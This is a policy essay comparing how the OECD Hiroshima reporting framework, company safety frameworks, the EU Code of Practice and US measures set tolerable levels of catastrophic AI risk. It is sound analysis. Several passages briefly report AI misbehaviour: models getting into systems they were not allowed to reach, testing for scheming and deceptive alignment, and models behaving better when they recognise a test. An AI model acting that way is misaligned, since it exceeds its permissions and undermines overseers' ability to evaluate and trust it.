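The OECD describes testing in secure environments and gradual release, in which developers widen access to a model in stages. Companies were fitting AI into their existing governance structures through specialised committees, board oversight and incident response plans. The OECD (2025) stressed in its press release that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and mitigate risk. Developers using such methods could still accept almost any level of risk, because a company may measure a danger precisely and then decide to accept it.

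The OECD acknowledges that comparability between the reports is "sometimes limited". One cause is the framework's broad definition of advanced AI, which let frontier developers and small teams working on regional language models answer the same questions. Hersey (*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, 2025) attributes part of the wide variation between the reports to the unstructured form, and notes how much companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their governance.

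Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the reports. They studied 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed some of the people who had designed or used the framework. Most organisations did not clearly distinguish safeguards already in place from ones they were planning or piloting. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so readers often could not tell how the models performed. About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links to other documents.

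Some of this vagueness came from the questions. Bogen and colleagues point out that many asked whether an organisation does something, and companies tended to answer just as generally. But every company answered the same questions, and some frontier developers still gave less detail than they could have. The researchers suggest that companies under the closest public scrutiny may prefer to control what they disclose by sending readers to documents they publish themselves.

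The reports' lengths give a rough idea of how much they vary. In Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, Microsoft's report is 60 pages long, OpenAI's is 30, Google's is 28 and Anthropic's is 10. The shortest, from a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, is nine pages.

### Three answers to the same questions

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered the first version of the questionnaire in April 2025, within three days of one another. The table shows what each company wrote on severe risk.

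| Question | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you classify risks, such as unreasonable ones? | "High" and "Critical" capability levels, plus a scale from acceptable to unacceptable risk | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for deceptive models | Refers to its website |
| How do you identify and test for them? | Chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy evaluations | Early-warning tests with an alert threshold; evaluations for self-proliferation and cyberattack, among others | Refers to its website |
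| Which metrics do you use? | Examples such as the frequency of flagged outputs | Safety, privacy and security benchmarks | Refers to its website |
| What follows from a worrying result? | Safeguards before release or, at the top level, before further development | Security and deployment safeguards, and possibly automated monitoring | Refers to its website |
| Is there a probability or a number of casualties? | No | No | No |

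The three companies gave the same answer to only one question in the section on risk identification. All of them answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) comes closest to setting a point at which development must stop. If a model reaches the "High" capability level, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must be in place before OpenAI develops it further, so development would have to stop if nobody could design adequate ones. OpenAI decides for itself whether a risk has been sufficiently minimised, and does not explain how small the risk has to be.

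OpenAI had stated the rule differently two months earlier. In an update for the Paris summit, dated the day the reporting framework opened, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it could continue developing only models with a "post-mitigation score" of "high" or below. Under that rule, the company rated the risk that remained after safeguards and stopped development if the rating was too high. In the April report, the company asks whether the safeguards are sufficient. The two rules could easily lead to the same decision, but the February rule required a rating of the remaining risk, which is closer to what a shared limit would need.

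In the same answer, OpenAI says it also classifies risks by likelihood and impact and compares them with "defined risk thresholds", which separate acceptable risks from those that need mitigation and from "unacceptable risks (above tolerance and requiring redesign, escalation, or avoidance)". This second scale is more promising because it includes likelihood and uses almost exactly the vocabulary of tolerable risk.

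The scale comes from the company's general system for managing business risk. It covers compliance, reputation and operations as well as security, and it measures impact on OpenAI as well as on others. A reader cannot tell whether a small chance of a pandemic and a large chance of bad publicity would fall in the same band. A risk above tolerance also does not have to end a project, since "escalation" only passes the decision to someone more senior.

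Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is weaker on consequences but better on measurement. Google's Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could heighten the risk of severe harm if unaddressed. One set covers misuse, and the other covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The G7 left deception out of the code's list of risks, so Google reported more than the code asks for on this point.

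Google sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level because it tests its models only at intervals, and a model might pass that level between two tests. For example, if a model counts as dangerous when it can complete 80 of 100 test tasks, and models gain up to ten tasks between tests, the alert would have to be set at 70 or lower. Google writes that it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up and the safety margin becomes too small.

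Google's response after the alert is less certain. Google describes protecting the model's weights, filtering misuse and training the model to behave safely, and says automated monitoring "may be applied" for deceptive models. Its answers on identifying risks and on how testing leads to action do not mention halting development. The section on identifying risks also omits biological and chemical weapons, which version 1 of the questionnaire allowed, although Google's framework covers them.

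Anthropic wrote much less. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), it answered seven of the eight questions on identifying and evaluating risk by naming a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. It answered the eighth with "yes". It gave more detail on a few other subjects, such as how it trains staff in its safety policy.

There is a reasonable case for answering with links, since a company that describes its policy in several places is likely to contradict itself eventually, and Anthropic's policy is far more detailed than a questionnaire answer would be. But the linked pages can change. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the part of the hub that most of these answers cite, now describes a compliance framework for SB 53, a law California adopted five months after the report. Readers can therefore no longer use the report's links to find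 what Anthropic told the OECD in April 2025.

Anthropic's hub describes "capability and usage thresholds" linked to required security and deployment safeguards. The OECD's article on risk thresholds had gone further, listing Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose frameworks include thresholds at which risks "would be unacceptable". In Anthropic's hub and Google's report, crossing a threshold instead means that the company must do more before continuing.

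### What lies behind the links

The reports rely heavily on the companies' safety policies, but comparing those policies directly is of limited help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 10 per cent on one measure of risk tolerance and scored every company below 25 per cent on defining it. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The G7 used similarly undefined adjectives in 2023, and the companies have not supplied the missing definitions.

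The policies also change often. OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on the day its Hiroshima report appeared. Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework that September to include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and added a new kind of capability level in April 2026. The September addition is welcome because Google's report to the OECD left out the step of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But as the scoring exercise also found, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened commitment without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

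OpenAI now has two relevant documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, and its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach. OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a regulator trying to find out how much risk the company accepts would first have to ask which definition applies.

Outsiders can most easily check the statements in the reports that name another organisation, because that organisation can confirm or deny them. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British government institutes on testing, and that Apollo Research, a British organisation, had tested its model o1 for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own goals. Google wrote that outside groups, including "a government body", had tested Gemini 1.5, but did not name them. Bogen and colleagues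 recommend that companies make clear which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what result.

### Whether disclosure can lead to a common level

The OECD defends the framework by arguing that disclosure comes first. Companies learn to describe their practices and see how others do it, and over time their descriptions become more alike. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff. Demanding a common numerical threshold from the start would also be rash. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), including Perset, concede in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Collecting what companies already do is therefore a sensible place to begin.

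The OECD can also point to progress. Participants in the first round asked for structured answers and separate tracks for different kinds of organisation, and version 2.0 introduced both within 16 months of the framework's launch. In *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, a guide for new reporters, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) collected good practices from the first round for others to follow. Sixteen of the original 25 organisations returned, including four of the five frontier developers.

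Critics can reply that free-form answers will never produce a common level of accepted risk, however many companies supply them. OpenAI's "High" and Google's Critical Capability Levels both trigger extra safeguards, but a government could not tell from the reports which company accepts more risk. It would need to know what abilities each label covers and how well the safeguards have to work. Suppose both labels described the same ability, but one company required safeguards that stopped 90% of misuse attempts and the other required 99%. With the same number of attempts, the first company would accept ten times as many successful ones, yet both could truthfully report that they apply safeguards at their threshold.

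The critics are right about the level of risk. Practices have become easier to compare as the reporting framework has been used, but a company has good reasons to keep its accepted level of risk to itself. A developer that admitted to a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year would draw press coverage that a competitor could avoid by publishing nothing. Participants in the first round strongly objected to any ranking of reports because it could penalise honesty. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met the same resistance when they proposed a scoring system to 11 of the reporting organisations. The worry has some basis, because a ranking that rewarded detail would put Microsoft's 60-page report above Anthropic's ten-page one, whichever company was safer. But companies do not have to defend lax thresholds as long as nobody compares them.

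Rewards for reporting might change this, but they are currently weak. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had reported by the time Bogen and colleagues wrote, and about half of their survey respondents knew the framework only in outline. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could favour companies with meaningful reports when awarding contracts or funding. A government that did so could also decide that a report without a threshold was not meaningful.

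The tick boxes in version 2.0 do not show the level of risk developers accept either, but the OECD could ask every developer about the same hypothetical case. If a controlled trial found that a model doubled the progress novices made towards a biological weapon, would the company release it, with which safeguards, and what result would make it cancel the release? The answers would be comparable, and no company would have to publish a probability of catastrophe. A company might act less strictly than it said it would, but outsiders could then point to its specific answer.

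The reports of October 2026 are the first full round in which frontier developers had to answer question 1A, on the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable. The OECD plans to cover the reports it received by 1 September in its next review, which had not appeared by early December. If the review compares the thresholds, governments will at least see the range they would have to negotiate within. If the OECD only describes common practices, as it did in 2025, outside researchers will have to make the comparison from the published reports.

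## How far American and European rules agree on tolerable risk

Neither the United States nor the European Union has stated how much catastrophic risk from AI it will tolerate. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to keep risks acceptable and lets each developer define "acceptable", though the European Commission can now challenge the definition. The United States asks developers for early access to models with strong hacking abilities and for a promise to check their own controls. Both governments agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to look for shared thresholds.

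### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, at the invitation of the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, with thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, to give examples of situations that would cross them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below them. The next day, the EU and ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, announced that they would work on shared thresholds and bring proposals to Paris.

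Many companies have published the safety policies they promised in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR's 2025 list of twelve published policies includes ten of the sixteen original signatories and two companies that joined later, Nvidia and Magic. Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung are among the signatories missing from the list. But most of the published thresholds only trigger extra safeguards and do not mark any risk as intolerable.

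The closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no risk thresholds. France had organised the summit around other subjects, such as investment and AI in the public interest. This broke no government's promise, since ministers had only stated an ambition to set thresholds. A G7 plan to agree on a limit later could be dropped in the same way each time the presidency changed hands.

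The Hiroshima process keeps some of the language companies agreed to in Seoul in 2024. Question 1A of the OECD's reporting framework nearly repeats their promise, with "unreasonable" in place of "intolerable".

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that a model's abilities could do serious damage across the EU to public health, safety, security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

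The Commission appointed independent experts to turn these duties into working instructions, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies may decline to sign the code, but the underlying law still binds them. *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, describes the code as the default way of showing compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

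Signatories have to examine four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. The examples in a Commission press release, quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The EU thus explicitly names loss of control, which the G7's agreed texts since 2025 have left out.

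The developer then has to decide whether each risk is acceptable. The code's fourth commitment sets out the procedure:

1. For each of the four risks, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the current model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that they are acceptable.
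3. It compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for weak tests and unreliable safeguards.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again.

These are acceptance criteria in the strict sense, because the developer must use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. According to the text of the EU code reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that decision covers developing and using the model as well as putting it on the market. The Hiroshima code has no such requirement.

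The developer still decides how much risk is tolerable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must define their risk tiers in advance, so that they cannot loosen their tolerance when a release is near. This stops them from doing so when it is most tempting, but does much less about a developer that set lax tiers at the start or rewrites them between models.

Estimates of probability are also optional, though each tier must be based on capabilities. Two signatories could therefore set the same biological tier but require quite different safeguards above it, and each could justify its choice in writing. The drafters had some reason to leave estimates optional, because few people in 2025 could have produced a defensible probability for any of the four risks, and a compulsory number would probably have been made up.

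The justification does at least go to a body with legal powers. BCLP, an international law firm, notes that signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's department for these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. They must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. Unlike the OECD's staff, the AI Office can ask why a company thinks its tiers are strict enough.

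### How the Commission can enforce the Act

The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. The process is roughly as follows. The Commission may demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers remedies. It may then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

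The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If a developer offers commitments during the dialogue, one of these powers lets the Commission make them legally binding and close the case. For example, a company might promise not to release any model above a certain biological tier until outside testers had failed to defeat its safeguards. The Commission could make that promise binding, and other developers would learn what had satisfied the Commission. A European level of tolerable risk could develop this way, case by case, without a vote.

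The Commission has not yet set such a level, and the Act does not require it to. To order mitigation based on its own evaluation, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level, a standard that is also undefined. A company could challenge the order before the EU's Court of Justice, which would then have to decide what evidence makes a concern substantiated.

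### What Washington asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

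Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This period may end well before the public gets access. Trump expressly ruled out treating this part of the order as authority to require licensing or preclearance.

The American and European thresholds determine which models are covered, not how much risk is tolerable. The NSA decides which models officials would like to examine, but the order includes no instructions for what should follow if a model does badly in the examination. The EU's presumption of coverage is based on a figure of 10^25 operations. The two thresholds will not always cover the same models. A small model built for hacking could meet the American threshold but fall below the European one, while a very large model with poor hacking skills would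 meet only the European one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several ways a voluntary scheme can leave gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the danger. The briefing also notes that storing sensitive model details in government systems would attract attackers.

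Outsiders cannot check how far the administration has dealt with these problems, because it has not published the voluntary framework. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune in August, reported critics' worry that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group on AI policy, and its allies asked for publication in a letter to the president on 9 September. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information. Secrecy makes sense for a test of hacking ability, since a developer could train a model to do badly on it and an attacker could learn from it. It is harder to justify for the scheme's rules, such as who may take part and how officials choose the trusted partners.

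The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the whole process.

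The clause on unintended hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their own models had got into systems they were not supposed to reach. The administration has therefore signed a domestic text about unintended model behavior, a subject that the G7's May declaration reduced to "design flaws". The Congressional Research Service observed in July that federal policy had apparently shifted from AI safety to AI security, but by the end of September policy had moved partly back toward safety.

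In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories conceded that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. Earlier the same day, however, Trump had promised that the government would not back "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. Some of the steps were things the companies already did or had promised to do.

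The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the six companies have now accepted:

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for its technical controls |
| January 2027 | Brought its own minimum standards for the controls into force and, if possible, convened independent board members to check on compliance |

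The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan points out, and the auditors have no deadline. The January standards matter most for tolerable risk. If a company's standards included a point at which it would hold back a model, the auditor could check whether the company had respected it, and the accord would begin to resemble the European procedure. But an auditor could certify a company's controls as excellent no matter how dangerous its model was if the standards covered only monitoring and access rights.

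### Where the two sides meet

| Part of an agreement | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Cyberattack in the order; cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking in the accord |
| Level of risk | Each developer's own, fixed in advance | None; a classified threshold decides which models officials examine |
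| Measurement | The developer's tests, with outside evaluators in most cases | A classified cyber benchmark, and the companies' own monitoring |
| Judge | The developer, then the Commission, then the EU's court | The NSA on coverage; the company, its auditor and its board on controls |
| Consequence | Added safeguards, restriction or recall, and fines | None in the order or the accord |

The American and European lists of harms largely overlap. Both sides name cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and unintended hacking is at least one form of losing control of a model. The remaining European entry, harmful manipulation, would be the hardest for Washington to accept, since Vice President Vance has attacked European rules on online content, but a joint list could leave it out.

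Both sides also want testing before release, though for partly different reasons. European developers test to find out whether they may release a model. The American order also uses early access for defense. Officials are to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so these organizations can find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

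If a model could break into most hospital networks unaided, a developer following the EU Code of Practice would compare it with the developer's cyber risk tiers. If the risk were unacceptable, the developer would have to hold the model back or strengthen the safeguards. Under the American order, the developer could offer the model to the government and then to selected defenders, and could legally release it to everyone afterwards. The American procedure might well leave hospitals safer for a while, since defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws. But it would never require officials to decide whether the risk remaining at public release was tolerable.

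Outside assessment is the overlap most likely to mislead, because the two sets of rules cover different things. Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether a company's controls work. Under the European code, independent evaluators test the model itself, unless the developer can show that it is no riskier than one already assessed or cannot find a qualified evaluator. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its policy without checking whether the tests were hard enough, and an evaluator might defeat the safeguards without reading the board's minutes. A company could hire one firm to do both, and governments that wanted to rely on each other's results would have to require this.

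The legal consequences differ most. The Commission can order a recall and impose a fine. American officials have no such power under either text, although a company that publicly broke its promises might face claims that it had deceived customers or investors. American officials do have export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days after Trump had disclaimed licensing. Washington can therefore act faster and more drastically than Brussels, but a developer can predict a European decision somewhat better, because the Commission must follow a procedure and give reasons that a court can review.

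Four of the accord's six signatories have also signed the safety and security chapter of the European code, if xAI's parent counts as the same company. Those four must already compare any models they sell in Europe with risk tiers set in advance, so both governments could use the same test results. Meta, which refused the European code, and Nvidia have accepted outside auditors under the accord, so it covers companies that have not signed the code.

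### What the Hiroshima code could translate

Neither side's main documents rely on the Hiroshima code, though it would be a natural link between them. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7 or the OECD, and neither Mascellino nor Rugaber and colleagues mention any of them in their accounts of the accord. The AI Act provides for codes of practice that take "international approaches" into account but does not name one. In 2023, however, the Commission presented the Hiroshima texts as a complement to the coming AI Act. Most of the references are from the Hiroshima process to EU and American documents. The OECD's form lists the EU Code of Practice and the American NIST framework among the documents a company can say it uses.

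The OECD could build on this by publishing a table that lists each Hiroshima action beside the matching European commitments and layer of the American accord. Action 1, on testing and mitigation, corresponds to the European commitments on analysing risk and deciding whether it is acceptable, and to the accord's first layer. Action 5, on risk-management policies, corresponds to the European safety framework and to the minimum standards due in January. A company would then describe its biological-weapons threshold once, and note which regulator or auditor had examined it and whether they had tested the model or only read the paperwork.

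This would help most with vocabulary. "Systemic risk", "covered frontier model" and "advanced AI system" cover overlapping but different groups of models, so officials can agree in a meeting and then apply the agreement to different products. It would also take little effort and would not need a new text from the G7 leaders.

However, a concordance cannot supply a missing level of risk. If the European column contained a company's risk tier and the American column was empty, the Hiroshima code could not be used to match them. The concordance would also leave out the most informative evidence, because the NSA's results are classified and companies send their full Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence. The two governments would need a separate channel to share that evidence, which the G7's proposed high-level group could provide if the United States agreed to use it.

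### A numerical limit, worked through

To illustrate a shared limit with invented figures, the United States and the EU could agree that no developer's models may carry more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people.

If ten developers are exactly at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100, or about 1 in 100. The public therefore faces about ten times the annual risk allowed for one company, even though that limit sounds very strict.

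In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the British Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability from a single major industrial activity is above 1 in 5,000 per year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 per year. The invented limit is ten times looser. A government might defend it by pointing to the benefits of AI, but it would have to make that argument in public.

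Ten developers would each have to keep their risk below 1 in 100,000 to bring the total down to 1 in 10,000. An eleventh developer would then push the total over, unless the other ten accepted lower limits. A limit per developer would also allow a company with one model as much risk as a company with thirty.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in a common training technique could affect all of them at once. If the risks were perfectly correlated, the chance of any event in a year would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but an event at one company would mean an event at all ten. For deliberate misuse, the attacker would pick the company with the weakest safeguards, so the average risk across companies would be a poor measure of the danger.

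The limit as worded also applies equally to an accident that kills 1,000 people and a pandemic that kills ten million, yet nobody would accept them at the same frequency. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the deaths, the limit for ten million deaths would be 1 in 100 million per year. Most people who worry about catastrophic AI risk worry about the larger event, for which estimates are weakest.

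### What could show that a developer meets the limit

It would take far too long to show from a clean record that a developer's risk is tolerably low. If a developer has no catastrophe in n years, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its yearly risk is below roughly 3/n. Showing a risk below 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years for ten developers together, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

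The alternative is to break the risk into steps and estimate each one, as nuclear engineers do with chains of equipment failures. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to use a developer's model to make a biological weapon, the safeguards fail against one attempt in 100, and one in 1,000 of the groups that get help kills 1,000 people. The yearly risk is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the limit.

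Testers can measure the safeguards' failure rate reasonably well. If expert attackers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the rate is probably below 1 per cent, at least against attackers of that skill. Laboratory trials can show roughly how much the model helps a novice. Intelligence agencies and biologists have to estimate how many groups are trying and how likely they are to succeed outside a laboratory, and an honest estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If one in 100 of the groups that got help from the model succeeded, the developer's risk would be 1 in 1,000 with the same test results.

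The estimate also depends on what counts as the model causing the event. Some of those groups might have succeeded with a textbook or a competitor's model, and investigators might never learn which tools the attackers had used. A shared limit would need a rule for deciding when a model caused an event, and that rule would raise the baseline problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe again.

The probability of loss of control is even harder to estimate, because there are no attempts to count and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. A developer could offer a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman, speaking on the day of the accord, wanted the company to be able to make "very confident safety cases". Such a case could persuade a regulator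 that a particular failure is unlikely, but it could hardly show whether the probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

### Why governments may prefer capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, officials only have to determine whether the model did the task. They can do this in days, before release, and two governments that run the same test on the same model should get about the same result. The test can also be as secret as the NSA's benchmark.

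The political advantages of avoiding a numerical limit are at least as large. A minister who announced that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths was acceptable would have trouble explaining that number before a disaster and would be blamed for it afterward, while nearly everyone would support extra safeguards for models that can help make weapons. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation do publish such numbers, but the public could already picture the worst accidents those technologies might cause.

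The drawback of a capability threshold is that it stays the same when the risk changes. Trump's order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. If it works, the same model would become less dangerous without becoming less capable, and a threshold set in 2026 would be too strict by 2028. The threshold could instead become too lenient if criminals got better at defeating safeguards.

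Governments could combine the two by setting a limit on risk and calculating how effective safeguards must be to meet it. In the invented example, with a limit of 1 in 10,000, ten attempts a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance that each succeeds, safeguards must stop at least 99 per cent of attempts. The governments would publish that requirement for any model above the biological threshold, and testers could check it with the 300 trials. If intelligence agencies later counted a hundred groups instead of ten, the requirement would rise to 99.9 per cent and the number of trials to about 3,000. The NSA is better placed than the Commission to count the groups, and the Commission already has the power to make a company meet the requirement.

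## Whether an agreement without China can set a limit

If the United States and the EU agreed that safeguards must stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse a dangerous model, a developer in Beijing could still publish an equally capable model with no safeguards. How much this would weaken the agreement would depend on how soon the Chinese model arrived and which harm the two sides wanted to prevent.

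### Why a limit on one side might fail

A pathogen or malicious software does the same damage wherever the model that helped to make it was trained. Chinese companies publish the most capable models that anyone can download. These models trail the best American systems by some months. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards with a little further training, and no regulator can recall the copies. A G7 rule that kept a dangerous ability from the public would therefore only delay its spread.

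A one-sided limit might also tempt the other side to overtake. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who works on both AI policy and economic relations with China, said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". He ranked this above worries about safety and jobs, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. A government with that view will be reluctant to accept any limit that might end its companies' lead.

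Some companies' policies already allow for less cautious competitors. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. G7 governments would probably face demands for a similar clause in a shared limit. Even without such a clause, a limit on marginal risk would loosen, because each capable model that anyone can download raises the baseline against which other models are judged.

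### What a limit would still achieve

The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a new dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model that a G7 government can regulate. A limit on these companies would work against accidents during development even if China never joined. It would only delay misuse, though, and the value of that delay depends on how quickly defenders can use the extra time.

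Suppose an American company finishes a model that can break into hospital software, Chinese developers publish an equivalent seven months later, and hospitals need nine months to repair the flaws. If the company released its model at once, attackers would have nine months to exploit them. A limit that gave only defenders access would cut that by more than three-quarters, to two months, because attackers would have to wait for the Chinese version. The same delay would help much less against biological weapons. If better vaccines and detection took five years, it would cut the exposure only from 60 months to 53.

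The Chinese version might also take longer to arrive if the American model stayed private. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, but this is difficult if they cannot query the stronger model. American companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. Chinese laboratories do strong research of their own, though, so the extra delay may not be long.

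Trump's worry about losing the lead applies more to limits on training than to limits on release. A company that withholds a model gives up revenue but can still use it for its own research. Protecting against loss of control would require limiting internal use too, which could significantly reduce American companies' lead. But an American company's closest competitor is often another American company, as OpenAI was when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, and a G7 limit would apply to both.

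Size does not explain why the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code in about five months, although supporters of a G7 limit also argue that a small group agrees sooner. The United States and China, a group of two, took almost three years to get from agreeing to talk about AI to agreeing on an incident channel. Large groups can also be quick when a text requires little of them. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus. China and the G7 countries were among its 123 co-sponsors, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Diplomacy*. China has thus accepted the main phrase of the Hiroshima texts, though in a resolution about sustainable development.

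### How far behind Chinese developers are

On 20 November 2026 Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, which he called second-tier, and they were ordering few, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his own government's export policy, and his estimate covered only chips. Chinese models are much closer to American ones, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came near the best American systems in July.

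Chinese developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, designing models that need less computing power, or renting foreign hardware. The shortage should matter more as training runs grow and companies try to run many copies of a model at once. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If the restrictions work, the gap will widen and a G7 limit will provide more time.

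Each side interprets the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Bessent said in June that the Chinese would discuss AI only "because we are ahead". Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

The gap that matters for a limit is the delay before a particular dangerous ability becomes freely available, and governments could measure it. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models, so American and European testers can run the same biological and cyber tests on them without Beijing's permission. The gap they find might differ a good deal from the gap on general benchmarks. Attackers also do not always need the best model. Bessent said that people were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, which suggests that a limit on the newest American systems would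 not prevent some of the harm already happening.

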